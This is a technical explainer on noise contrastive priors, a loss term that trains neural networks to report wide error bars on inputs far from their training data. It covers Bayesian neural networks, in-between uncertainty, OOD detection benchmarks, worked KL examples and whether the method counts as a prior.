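# Noise contrastive priors: training neural networks to report high uncertainty far from their training data

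## Why do neural networks report low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs?

A noise contrastive prior (NCP) is an extra term in a neural network's training loss that trains the network to give a wide spread of possible outputs for inputs away from its training data. Hafner, Tran and colleagues proposed it in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018), mainly for regression, where a network predicts a number, and for active learning, where a model's uncertainty decides which examples to label next.

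A one-dimensional example shows the problem the method addresses. Suppose the true curve is a sine wave with a slight slope, and the network is trained on noisy measurements from only two separate bands of x, with more noise at higher x. The data constrain the curve tightly inside each band, but many different curves fit equally well between the bands, and even more fit beyond them. A good model's error bars should therefore be about as wide as the scatter in the measurements inside the bands and much wider everywhere else, but standard networks often give narrow error bars throughout.

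The error bars summarise the model's predictive distribution, p(y | x), which assigns a probability to each possible output y at the input x. Both aleatoric noise and epistemic uncertainty can widen this distribution. Aleatoric noise is randomness in the output itself, such as measurement scatter, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge of the function. More data can remove only the epistemic uncertainty, and only if the data is collected in the right place. Active learning depends on distinguishing the two, because a label from a merely noisy region reveals little about the function.

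An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those produced by the process that generated the training data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) points out that the term has no agreed mathematical definition. The paper counts an input as OOD if it is improbable or impossible under the distribution of training inputs. By either criterion, the gap between the two bands is OOD, even though it lies in the middle of the data.

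Two scores recur in this literature, and lower is better for both. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far the predicted mean misses. Negative log predictive density (NLPD) is −ln p(y | x) at the true output, so it also depends on the error bars. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ it equals

½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

When the predicted mean is off by 1, the NLPD is about 1.4 if σ is 1 and about 48.6 if σ is 0.1. The RMSE is the same in both cases.

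### What a variance output learns

An ordinary regression network outputs one number. To give it error bars, we change the last layer to output a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which define a normal predictive distribution. Maximum likelihood training then looks for the weights that make the training outputs most probable, which means minimising the NLPD formula above, summed over the training points.

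For a given miss r, that formula is smallest when σ² = r². The variance output thus learns the typical squared miss around each training input. This is a reasonable estimate of aleatoric noise, provided the network has not simply threaded its curve through every point. (With few points and many weights it may do exactly that, and then the variance shrinks along with the misses.)

The loss sums over training points only, so nothing in it rewards a large σ² in the gap between the bands of training data or penalises a small one. The network still outputs a value there because the same weights serve every input, but that value is whatever the layers carry over from the bands. D'Angelo and Henning note that the usual losses calibrate uncertainty where training inputs fall and leave it uncontrolled elsewhere, unless the training includes out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Even a perfect noise estimate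 in the gap would be the wrong quantity, since it leaves out uncertainty about where the curve goes.

### Distributions over weights

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) represents that ignorance by keeping many candidate functions. It has a probability distribution over some or all of its weights, rather than a single value for each. The weight prior p(θ) is chosen before seeing data, where θ denotes all the weights. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the data D to give the posterior p(θ | D), which gives more probability to weight settings that explain the data and that the prior does not rule out. The network predicts by averaging over the posterior. Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among the candidate functions about the mean.

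Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of ordinary size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(θ), whose parameters one adjusts to maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the data:

L(q) = Σₙ E_q[ ln p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) ] − KL( q(θ) ‖ p(θ) ).

The first term is the log probability of the training outputs, averaged over weights drawn from q, and it pulls q towards weights that fit the data. The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on the order of the two. It penalizes q for departing from the weight prior. Without this penalty, q could shrink onto the single best-fitting setting of the weights, and the error bars would lose their epistemic part. The bound falls short of the true log probability by the KL divergence from q to the posterior, so raising the bound brings q closer to the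 posterior.

Bayes by Backprop (BBB), which Charles Blundell and colleagues published in 2015, is a common way to do this by gradient descent. It usually gives each weight its own mean and standard deviation. Each training step draws a set of weights, runs the network, and adjusts the means and standard deviations along the gradient of the bound. Hafner and colleagues use BBB with an independent normal prior on the weights as their Bayesian baseline.

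The first term of the bound concerns the training points and the second concerns the weights, so neither contains an input from the gap. The width of the error bars there is therefore a by-product of which functions the prior allows and which of those fit the data.

### What a weight prior implies about the function

An independent normal prior on weights is easy to write down, but it is hard to tell what it implies about the output at a particular x. Many weight settings give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. A single weight has no meaning by itself, so one cannot express a belief such as "the output is uncertain here" by choosing a prior for that weight.

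Even the overall scale of a network's outputs is hard to predict from the prior on its weights. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that uses a common prior, a standard normal on every weight. With four hidden layers of 50 units each, the output at the origin has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000, although the data are normally rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the weight variance by the number of inputs to each layer fixes this. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network to the same one-dimensional data with and without such scaling, and both versions fitted the data well but differed greatly in their uncertainty elsewhere.

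The architecture matters as much as the prior. As a network's layers grow infinitely wide, its prior over functions becomes, under suitable scaling, a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions defined by a kernel. The kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. Exact inference is then possible. With the widely used squared-exponential kernel, the dependence falls off with distance, so uncertainty starts at the same high level everywhere and drops only near data, as one wants in the two-band problem. With the kernel that comes from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged), prior uncertainty varies across inputs, and in D'Angelo and Henning's tests the dependence between outputs did not track distance. Cosine units gave nearly the squared-exponential behaviour. D'Angelo and Henning found the same pattern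 in networks of finite width, which they fitted with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as a reference for the exact posterior.

Their more basic objection does not depend on neural networks. If a model has only two candidate functions, and they differ at every input, a little data is enough to identify the right one. Epistemic uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, including at inputs nobody has observed, even though Bayes' rule has been applied correctly. High uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs requires a prior rich enough to include functions that agree on the data but disagree elsewhere.

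Such richness can also reduce accuracy. On data with a periodic pattern, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 with a squared-exponential kernel, but you could no longer tell from the periodic model's uncertainty where the training data had been. I would not call that model overconfident if the pattern does continue. A normal weight prior is a problem because it commits the user to some assumption of this kind without making clear which one.

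### Gaps between clusters

The approximation q can also make uncertainty too low between the bands in the two-band case. BBB usually draws each weight independently, which is called a factorised or mean-field approximation. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this approximation on a noisy sine wave with two clusters of inputs, using one hidden layer of 50 units. The factorised network's error bars were about as narrow between the clusters as on them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with the same kind of network, gave wider error bars in the gap, so the narrow ones in this test came from the approximation rather than the model.

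They then looked for the same failure in nine standard regression data sets. The usual random test set rarely leaves a gap in the training data, so they made "gap splits", one for each input variable. For each split, they sorted the data by that variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the two outer thirds. The factorised network performed about as well as the best alternative on seven of the data sets but failed badly on the other two, Energy and Naval. The table gives average NLPD for networks with one hidden layer and tanh units, with the sign of the published log-likelihoods reversed.

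| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.12 | 104.53 | −5.48 | 260.25 |
| Factorised variational BNN | 0.82 | 100.16 | −5.79 | 385.33 |
| Full-covariance variational BNN | 1.76 | 9.22 | −3.37 | −2.18 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.82 | 6.49 | −6.40 | 15.66 |

The last two methods let weights vary together. Full-covariance inference does so within the variational approximation, using a covariance matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of weights. Linearised Laplace fits a normal distribution around the best weights, using the curvature of the loss, and treats the network as linear in its weights near that point. The Energy averages are imprecise (the factorised result has a standard error of 59), which suggests that a few splits account for most of the poor results. The Naval result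 of 385 is more reliable, with a standard error of 82. On both data sets, the factorised BNN gave no clearly better protection than a single network.

A network can report wide error bars in a gap between clusters of training data only if its weights vary in a coordinated way. For example, consider a curve made of straight pieces, with a bend between two clusters. Moving the bend while still passing through both clusters requires several weights to change together, each compensating for the others. When the weights are drawn independently, any variation that moves the bend also worsens the fit to the data. The data-fit term penalizes this heavily, so training removes the variation.

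For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed input weights, the failure follows from a short calculation. If the output weights wᵢ and the output bias b are independent, the variance of the output is

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] · φ(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b],

where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, a linear function of x, and φ is the ReLU. Each squared term is convex in x, and so is their sum. A convex function cannot be higher between two points than at the higher of the two, so the network cannot be certain at both clusters and uncertain in the middle. In their follow-up paper Foong and colleagues extended the argument to factorised normal distributions over all the weights. There the variance at a point between two others cannot exceed the sum of their variances, on certain lines such as those through the origin. A better optimiser or another weight prior would not help, because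 the limit lies in the family of distributions from which q comes.

In principle, deeper networks do not have this limit. The same paper proves that with two hidden layers, a factorised distribution can match any continuous mean and variance function arbitrarily closely. In practice, training did not find such solutions. Between two clusters, the error bars were often ten times narrower than those of exact inference in the corresponding Gaussian process, and adding layers did not help. Even when Foong and colleagues started training from weights that already gave wide error bars in the gap, maximising the bound narrowed them again.

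Poor uncertainty estimates can make active learning much worse than choosing labels at random. On the Naval dataset, a factorised network with one hidden layer started with 5 labels and added 50 more by highest predicted variance. It ended with an RMSE of 0.94, compared with 0.15 with random choice. The network kept choosing points from the outside of the data and missed whole clusters near the centre. The Gaussian process, which uses exact inference, had an RMSE of 0.12 with random choice and 0.04 with active choice. Exact inference thus helped a good deal on this problem, though D'Angelo and Henning warn that it need not help on every problem.

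### How BNNs perform in recent tests

Recent tests mostly use image classifiers and measure whether an uncertainty score ranks out-of-distribution (OOD) images above familiar ones. The results are usually summarized by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking inputs correctly is a weaker requirement than giving good error bars, since a model can do it while all of its uncertainties are too small.

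The results most favourable to BNNs come from small training sets. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained BNNs on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tested how well they could distinguish digits from images in four other collections. The entropy of the averaged prediction gave a mean AUROC of 0.918, against 0.733 for the same score from an ordinary network. Some of that gap may be because the BNN also classified digits more accurately (95.2% against 88.3%). When both networks started from pretrained weights and were trained on 5,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the gap was much smaller, with 0.912 for the BNN and 0.905 for the ordinary network.

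Entropy mixes noise with epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is meant to isolate the epistemic part by measuring how much the sampled networks disagree, but it reached only 0.687 on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah attribute this low score to the normal weight prior, because mutual information did well on the digits, where they used a mixture of two normals as the prior. The two experiments also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the explanation is plausible but untested. An earlier paper, *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025), had already treated the weakness of mutual information as a known problem and proposed measuring disagreement before the network converts its outputs into probabilities. With this change, the epistemic score matched entropy on a range of tests.

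The advantage disappears at full scale. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods in *probly*, a software package and benchmark. With ImageNet photographs as the familiar data, their BNN had an AUROC of 0.778 on clearly different images, compared with 0.779 for a single ordinary network and 0.820 for a deep ensemble (several networks trained separately). On images closer to the training classes, the BNN did worse than the single network, at 0.748 against 0.777. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, there was a wider gap on clearly different images, with 0.835 for the BNN and 0.912 for the single network. BNNs can therefore beat ordinary networks when data are scarce, but a distribution over weights does not by itself ensure high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

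### A prior over inputs and outputs

Danijar Hafner, Dustin Tran, Timothy Lillicrap, Alex Irpan and James Davidson responded to the weakness of weight priors in 2018, in the paper they published at the UAI conference in 2019. If the belief one holds is "be uncertain away from the data", they argued, one should state it about inputs and outputs, where it is easy to express. They call this a data prior and write it as a product:

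p_prior(x, y) = p_prior(x) · p_prior(y | x).

The first factor, the input prior, defines the inputs where the belief applies, which should include OOD inputs. The second, the output prior, is the wide distribution the model should predict at those inputs. An NCP is a data prior whose inputs are training inputs with added noise, and training includes it as a term in the loss.

This includes the gap between the two bands in the objective, provided the input prior covers it. That condition is hard to meet. D'Angelo and Henning observe that all the methods they reviewed for giving a network's function chosen properties require specifying in advance the region of inputs where those properties should hold, and nobody knows that region for OOD inputs.

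## How does a noise contrastive prior change training?

An NCP generates OOD inputs by adding noise to the training inputs, so that some of the noisy inputs land outside the training data. Sampling evenly from everywhere outside the data is not well defined, because that space is infinite.

The name refers to noise contrastive estimation, an older technique in which a model learns what a data set looks like by learning to tell it apart from random noise. *Reliable uncertainty estimates for neural network predictions* (2020), a tutorial on NCPs with working code, explains that people often make these noise samples by perturbing the data.

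### The input prior

For a numerical input x, the perturbed input is

x̃ = x + ε,  with ε ~ Normal(0, σ_x²),

and every training step draws fresh noise. Over the N training inputs, this gives the input prior

p_prior(x̃) = (1/N) Σᵢ Normal(x̃; xᵢ, σ_x²).

The noisy inputs follow a blurred version of the training distribution. Their density is highest where training inputs are dense, extends past the edges of the data, and falls to nearly zero within a few σ_x.

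The share of perturbed inputs that land outside the regions containing training data depends on how large σ_x is compared with the width of those regions. The tutorial takes 40 training points from two bands, each about 0.4 wide, with a gap of the same width between them. If inputs are spread evenly over the bands, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 moves about 39% of them outside both bands, while a standard deviation of 0.04 moves only about 8%.

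The rest of the perturbed inputs stay among the training inputs, where the network ought to be confident. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) still perturb every input in *Reliable Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Neural Networks using Noise Contrastive Priors*, the workshop version of their paper. One could perturb only the inputs at the edge of the data, but finding the edge is an extra step that might be delicate. They report that perturbing everything did not affect performance, and they compare its effect inside the data to label smoothing, which trains a classifier on slightly softened labels.

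Even the noised inputs that fall outside the training data stay close to it. The method therefore relies on the boundary hypothesis, the claim that uncertainty trained near the edge of the training data spreads to all out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The loss does not enforce this. At distant inputs, the error bars still depend on how the network extrapolates, but it now extrapolates from an edge where the error bars are wide.

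Adding Gaussian noise makes no sense for a categorical feature such as an airline, so Hafner and colleagues switch each such feature to a different category with some fixed probability. In an experiment with ten binary features they used a probability of 0.25, so perturbation changed 2.5 features on average and left about 6% of inputs unchanged. Aboleth, a software library that includes NCP layers, uses a slightly different rule, described in its documentation, *ab.layers*. It replaces each category with a default probability of 0.1, drawing the new one evenly from all the categories. If the draw includes the old category, as the description implies, a binary feature changes only 5% of the time. For anyone who copied a flip probability from the paper into the library, binary features would then flip half as often as intended.

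### The output prior

At each perturbed input, the output prior is a normal distribution:

p_prior(ỹ | x̃) = Normal(μ_y, σ_y²).

Hafner and colleagues set the output prior's standard deviation to 1 in all their regression experiments. They also rescale the training outputs to mean 0 and variance 1, so the prior is about as wide as the spread of outputs in the data. A network that matches the prior at x̃ is as uncertain there as someone who knows the general range of the outputs but nothing about this particular input.

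One of the two usual choices for the centre μ_y is 0, which makes predictions return to the average training output as the input moves away from the data. A Gaussian process with a zero mean and a squared-exponential kernel does the same. The workshop version uses μ_y = 0, which is also the default in Aboleth, where the user can choose another constant. However, perturbed inputs that stay inside the data also get the target 0, so the term pulls correct predictions towards the average.

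With μ_y = y, the target distribution is centred on the label of the training input from which x̃ came. Hafner and colleagues adopted this in a later poster so that the network would generalise beyond the data while staying uncertain there. It resembles the much older practice of training on noisy copies of the inputs with their original labels, which makes a network's predictions smoother between data points. That practice trains the network to predict correctly under noise, whereas an NCP trains it to be uncertain. Setting μ_y = y does some of both, because the target distribution has the original label as its mean and a width set by σ_y.

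One can work out what this second choice implies at a given x̃. Several training inputs with different labels could have produced the same perturbed input. If the NCP term alone determined the prediction, the best mean would be an average of their labels,

m*(x̃) = Σᵢ kᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ,  with kᵢ = Normal(x̃; xᵢ, σ_x²),

in which nearby training inputs count most. Just beyond the edge of the data, this average stays close to the labels at the edge, so the predicted curve tends to level off. In a gap it moves from the labels on one side to those on the other. The best variance is σ_y² plus the variance of the labels under the same weights. Halfway between two training inputs labelled 1 and −1, for example, the best mean is 0 and the best variance is 2 when σ_y is 1. So the error bars become wider still where the neighbouring labels disagree. With μ_y = 0, the best mean and variance are 0 and σ_y²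 everywhere.

### The general loss

The training loss adds the new term to the usual one:

L(θ) = E[ −ln p(y | x, θ) ] + γ · E[ KL( p_prior(ỹ | x̃) ‖ p(ỹ | x̃, θ) ) ].

The first average runs over the training pairs and is the NLPD. The second runs over perturbed inputs and measures how far the model's predictive distribution is from the output prior, with γ setting its weight. The output prior comes first in the KL divergence, but according to the tutorial, Hafner and colleagues found no significant difference with the order reversed. Up to a constant, the second term is the loss from drawing outputs from the output prior at x̃ and training on them as if they were measurements, averaged over all possible draws.

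This loss works with any model that outputs a distribution, including an ordinary network with a mean output and a variance output. That network, however, can widen the distribution at x̃ only by raising the variance output, which is supposed to estimate aleatoric noise. The error bars would have the right width, but the model would represent that width as noise.

That mistake would matter a great deal in active learning. Hafner and colleagues choose which examples to label by their expected information gain, using an approximation from David MacKay's work in 1992:

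gain ≈ ½ ln(1 + v/σ²),

where v is the epistemic variance and σ² is the noise variance. Take an input where the two add up to 1.02. If v is 1.01 and σ² is 0.01, the gain is about 2.31. If the values are the other way round, it is about 0.005. The error bars are identical in both cases, yet in the second an active learner would have almost no reason to ask for a label there.

### Uncertain weights in the last layer

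The Bayesian version keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart. The network has ordinary hidden layers with single-valued weights. They turn an input x into a list of features h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, which feed both a mean output and a noise output σ²(x). Only the weights between the features and the mean output are uncertain. Each has an independent normal distribution with its own mean cₖ and standard deviation sₖ:

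μ(x) = Σₖ hₖ(x) wₖ + b,  with wₖ ~ Normal(cₖ, sₖ²).

For a given input the features are fixed numbers, so μ(x) is a sum of independent normal variables plus a constant. It is therefore exactly normal, with

mean m(x) = Σₖ hₖ(x) cₖ + b,

variance v(x) = Σₖ hₖ(x)² sₖ².

The variance v(x) is the model's epistemic uncertainty. Only the last layer has uncertain weights, so that a single pass through the network computes this variance exactly. If earlier layers had uncertain weights too, that uncertainty would pass through nonlinear units and the distribution of the mean would have no simple formula, though sampling could still estimate the KL divergence. Aboleth's NCP layer accepts uncertain weights in earlier layers, but its penalty omits the uncertainty they contribute.

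The loss becomes

L = −E_q[ ln p(y | x, w) ] + KL( Normal(μ_y, σ_y²) ‖ Normal(m(x̃), v(x̃)) ),

where q is the distribution over last-layer weights. Hafner and colleagues print this version without γ, which amounts to γ = 1. The workshop version also keeps the KL divergence from q to a normal weight prior as a third term. For one of their data sets, a collection of flight delays, they multiplied that term by 0.001, on the grounds that the NCP already regularises the network. The tutorial drops it.

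The NCP term compares the output prior with the distribution of the mean alone. It does not include σ²(x̃), so raising the noise output at a perturbed input cannot lower it. Training can lower the term only by changing m(x̃) or v(x̃), so the term acts on epistemic uncertainty.

This still leaves the noise output untrained away from the data. *Reliable uncertainty estimates for neural network predictions* adds a penalty that pushes the noise output at perturbed inputs towards a small preset value. This helps active learning by keeping σ² low in the information-gain formula where the data don't show how noisy the targets are. The preset value is a convention, though, and someone who wanted accurate total error bars in a region that might be very noisy would have to choose it differently.

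The variance formula is the sum of squared features from Foong and colleagues' convexity argument, so their limit on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units applies here too. It also applies to the leaky ReLU units that Hafner and colleagues use, which let a small fraction of a negative input through, because their squares are also convex. An NCP does not change the formula, so it could not widen the error bars in the gap of a network with one hidden layer, however long the training.

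With two or more hidden layers the obstacle disappears, because the features can rise and fall across the gap. For example, a feature that is 0 at every training input and 1 elsewhere, with a last-layer weight of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adds no variance at the training inputs and a variance of 1 elsewhere, without changing the predicted mean. Standard variational training did not find such solutions in Foong and colleagues' tests. The NCP term encourages them, since its gradient acts on the hidden layers as well as on the last-layer weights. All the networks in the workshop paper and the tutorial have at least two hidden layers.

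### One training step

Each training step takes a batch of training pairs and makes a perturbed copy of the inputs. Both sets of inputs go through the same hidden layers. For the original inputs, the step draws a set of last-layer weights from q and computes the NLPD of the true outputs. For the perturbed inputs, it calculates m(x̃) and v(x̃) from the formulas above, without drawing weights, and uses them to compute the KL divergence to the output prior. It then adds the two losses and uses the gradient of the sum to update every parameter.

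```
for each training step:
    x, y   = next batch of training pairs
    x_near = x + normal noise with std sigma_x     # or flip categories

    h, noise_var = hidden_layers(x)
    h_near, _    = hidden_layers(x_near)

    w        = w_mean + w_std * standard normal noise
    fit_loss = -log Normal(y; sum(h * w) + b, noise_var)

    m = sum(h_near * w_mean) + b
    v = sum(h_near^2 * w_std^2)
    ncp_loss = KL( Normal(prior_mean, sigma_y^2), Normal(m, v) )

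    loss = average(fit_loss) + gamma * average(ncp_loss)
    update hidden layers, noise output, w_mean, w_std and b
```

In the pseudocode, `prior_mean` is either 0 or the labels y of the same batch. The pseudocode leaves out the weight-prior term, as the tutorial does. Hafner, Tran and colleagues released the original code as *Noise Contrastive Priors*, which covers two of their active-learning experiments. The repository has been read-only since its owner archived it in April 2026.

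### A worked example

Suppose the last hidden layer has two features, and at some perturbed input they equal 1 and 2. The standard deviations of the two last-layer weights are 0.1 and 0.2. The variance of the mean is then

v = 1² × 0.1² + 2² × 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17.

For two normal distributions, the KL divergence in the NCP term has a closed form:

KL = ½ [ ln(v/σ_y²) + (σ_y² + d²)/v − 1 ],  where d = m(x̃) − μ_y.

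Let σ_y be 1 and let the predicted mean lie 0.2 from the centre of the output prior. Then

KL = ½ [ ln 0.17 + 1.04/0.17 − 1 ] ≈ 1.67.

The network's uncertainty is too low at this input. If training raises the second weight's standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.5, the variance becomes 0.01 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.01 and the KL divergence falls to about 0.02.

To find the best variance for a fixed mean, differentiate with respect to v:

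∂KL/∂v = ½ [ 1/v − (σ_y² + d²)/v² ].

This is zero when v = σ_y² + d², negative below that value and positive above it, so the KL divergence is smallest there. A network whose mean is off-centre therefore does best with error bars wider than σ_y. In the example, where the mean is 0.2 away, the best variance is 1.04. If the mean were 2 away, the best variance would be 5. Averaging the same calculation over all the training inputs that could have produced x̃ gives the label-variance result for μ_y = y.

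At the starting point, the derivative of the KL divergence is about −24 with respect to the second weight's standard deviation and about −3 with respect to the first's, so gradient descent raises the second much faster. The second derivative is larger in size because that weight's feature is larger and its standard deviation starts higher. The derivative with respect to the mean has size d/v, which drops from about 1.2 to 0.2 as the variance grows from 0.17 to 1.01, so the KL term does little to change the prediction once the error bars are wide.

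So far the example leaves out the training inputs. They share the last-layer weights, so raising the second standard deviation also widens the error bars on the data wherever the second feature is active. The data-fit term penalises this. When we average it over the weights, it equals

½ ln(2πσ²) + [ (y − m)² + v ] / (2σ²),

which is the ordinary NLPD formula with v added to the squared miss. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.1 and a training input has the same features as the perturbed one, 1 and 2. Raising v from 0.17 to 1.01 would then add 42 to the data-fit loss in order to save 1.65 on the NCP term, and training would reject the change. If the second feature is only 0.05 at the training input, the same change adds less than 0.03, and training accepts it.

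The method works only if the hidden layers compute different features for training inputs than for perturbed inputs outside the data. An NCP encourages the network to learn such features but does not guarantee that it will. If the features are similar for both kinds of input, the data-fit term can keep the error bars narrow on both.

### What the settings control

The noise size σ_x controls where the term acts. If it is very small, nearly all the perturbed inputs fall among the training inputs, so the term works against the data fit and does little to train the network outside that region. If it is very large, the perturbed inputs scatter so widely that few fall just past the edge of the data, where the network should change from confident to uncertain. The number of features also matters, because independent noise on d features moves an input by roughly σ_x√d. Hafner and colleagues used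 Normal(0, 0.5) for a one-dimensional problem and Normal(0, 0.1) for the flight data, which have eight input variables. The second number is a variance in their notation, though the tutorial's code uses 0.5 as a standard deviation. The exact value may not be critical, since their poster reports that the method was robust to the type of input noise.

The output width σ_y sets how uncertain the network should be at perturbed inputs, and the training data do not determine it. The default of 1 is a reasonable guess if outputs far from the training data span about the same range as those in the training set, which the user has to judge. If they vary ten times as much, even a network that matches a σ_y of 1 perfectly will be badly overconfident there.

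The weight γ decides how the two terms share the loss, and its effect is clearest where they disagree. Consider an input inside the data that turns up equally often as a training input and as a perturbed one. Hold the noise standard deviation at 0.1, set σ_y to 1 and let the predicted mean equal μ_y. If the network could choose v freely at that input, the best value would solve

v²/σ² + γv − γσ_y² = 0.

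| γ | Best variance of the mean | As a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

With γ = 1, the epistemic part of the error bars would be three times as wide as the noise, even where the data might determine the curve very well. The noise output can make this worse if it isn't fixed. Its best value is the average squared miss plus the epistemic variance v, so it grows with v, and a larger noise output weakens the pressure to keep v small. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because a real network cannot set v separately at each input and fewer perturbed inputs than training inputs land inside the data. Even so, it seems worth tuning γ and checking the error bars on held-out familiar data as well as on unfamiliar data. The tutorial's code uses a γ of 0.1.

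In the tutorial's training logs, the BNN trained more slowly with an NCP. It took about 14,000 passes through the data to reach a mean squared error of 0.043, compared with 8,000 without the NCP. After 8,000 passes with the NCP, the error was still 0.087. These are single runs on 40 data points, and the NCP run also dropped the weight prior, so the slowdown might not carry over to other problems.

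In Aboleth, each training step takes roughly twice the computation and twice the memory for intermediate results, because every input has a perturbed copy that also goes through the network. The KL formula takes almost no computation, and the NCP term adds no parameters. After training, the network no longer needs perturbed inputs. One forward pass gives the prediction, its epistemic variance and the noise estimate, whereas the tutorial's plain BNN estimated its epistemic uncertainty from 100 passes with different weights. The closed-form last layer makes the single pass possible, so a BNN of the same design without an NCP could also use one.

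## In what sense is it a prior?

A modeller chooses an ordinary Bayesian prior before seeing the data, and the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. An NCP enters training as a penalty in the loss, so it could also fairly be called a regulariser. Hafner and colleagues defend calling it a prior by describing the distribution over functions that it implies and by deriving the penalty from the variational bound that BNNs already use.

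### Fitting networks to imaginary data

To get a distribution over functions, Hafner and colleagues write down a prior predictive distribution, which gives the model's predictions before any real labels arrive:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | x̃, ỹ) p_prior(x̃, ỹ) dθ dx̃ dỹ.

Reading the integral from right to left, we draw imaginary inputs and outputs from the data prior, fit the network's weights to them, and use those weights to predict the output at x. The output prior is wide, so different draws produce networks whose predictions differ. Averaging over the draws therefore gives a wide distribution for y.

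This is a reasonable way to define a prior over functions, but the definition is incomplete. The distribution p(θ | x̃, ỹ) still depends on a prior over the weights, or on a training procedure that takes its place. The formula also doesn't specify how many imaginary pairs each network should fit. And training never computes the integral, because it fits the real and imaginary pairs together.

Hafner and colleagues compare the imaginary pairs to the "pseudo-data" of classical statistics. Suppose one wants to estimate how often a coin lands heads, starting from a Beta(α, β) prior. After k heads in n tosses, the most probable value is

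(k + α − 1) / (n + α + β − 2),

which is also the ordinary estimate from the real tosses plus α − 1 imaginary heads and β − 1 imaginary tails. A Beta(3, 3) prior adds two of each. After three heads in three tosses, the estimate is then 5/7 instead of 1.

The comparison shows how a penalty can act as imaginary data, but it fails on the most important point here, which is how that data affects uncertainty. Imaginary tosses make the belief about the coin narrower. Beta(3, 3) has a standard deviation of 0.19, while Beta(31, 31), with 30 imaginary heads and 30 tails, has one of 0.06. The imaginary outputs of an NCP are meant to make the belief wider. They can do this because the NCP term fits the distribution of the network's mean output to them, which treats each imaginary output as the value of a different possible function. The Beta prior instead treats the imaginary tosses as repeated measurements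 of one coin. A closer parallel would be to choose α and β so that the Beta distribution matches the heads rates of many different coins.

The amount of imaginary data differs too. A Beta(3, 3) prior adds four imaginary tosses no matter how many real ones follow, but an NCP adds a new imaginary pair for every real one.

### From weights to outputs

The other argument is in an appendix, where Hafner and colleagues start from the variational bound for a single training pair:

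E[ ln p(y | x) ] ≥ E[ E_q[ ln p(y | x, θ) ] − KL( q(θ) ‖ p(θ) ) ].

The outer average runs over training pairs. The KL divergence between weight distributions doesn't involve an input, so one can average it over perturbed inputs x̃ without changing it. The next step replaces it with a KL divergence between output distributions:

≈ E[ E_q[ ln p(y | x, θ) ] − E[ KL( q(μ(x̃)) ‖ p(μ(x̃)) ) ] ].

Here q(μ(x̃)) is the distribution of the predicted mean at x̃ when the weights are drawn from q, and p(μ(x̃)) is its distribution when they are drawn from the weight prior. When the penalty applies to outputs, one can choose a wide normal distribution for p(μ(x̃)) directly and do without a weight prior.

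The replacement relies on the fact that a one-to-one change of variables leaves a KL divergence unchanged. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network does not map weights to outputs one-to-one, so they write "≈" rather than "=".

The change could also avoid a practical failure, the collapse of the posterior over the weights to its prior. In BBB, every uncertain weight adds to the KL divergence. With few labels, the sum can outweigh the data fit, and the optimal q then stays near the weight prior and depends little on the data. *Reliable uncertainty estimates for neural network predictions* guards against this in its plain BNN, trained on 40 points, by multiplying the weight penalty by 0.1. A penalty on outputs alone doesn't hold the weights near a fixed distribution. The October 2018 version of the paper kept the weight penalty as an optional term, but Hafner and colleagues set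 its coefficient to zero because they found the NCP was enough.

Something like collapse might still happen in the outputs, since a network can lower the NCP term by matching the output prior everywhere. That might help explain why the tutorial's network trained more slowly with an NCP, although it eventually fit the data.

### What a single output leaves out

The replacement can only make the penalty smaller, because the map from weights to outputs is many-to-one. By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same function cannot make them easier to tell apart.

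The loss can be very large. Suppose a last layer has 200 independent weights, each with mean 0 under both the weight prior and q, and with a standard deviation of 1 under the prior and 0.1 under q. Each weight contributes 1.81 to the KL divergence between the weight distributions, for a total of about 362. The predicted mean at any one input is a weighted sum of these weights, so its standard deviation under q is also a tenth of its standard deviation under the prior. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is therefore 1.81, whatever the features are, and penalizing it instead of the divergence between the weight distributions makes the penalty 200 times smaller.

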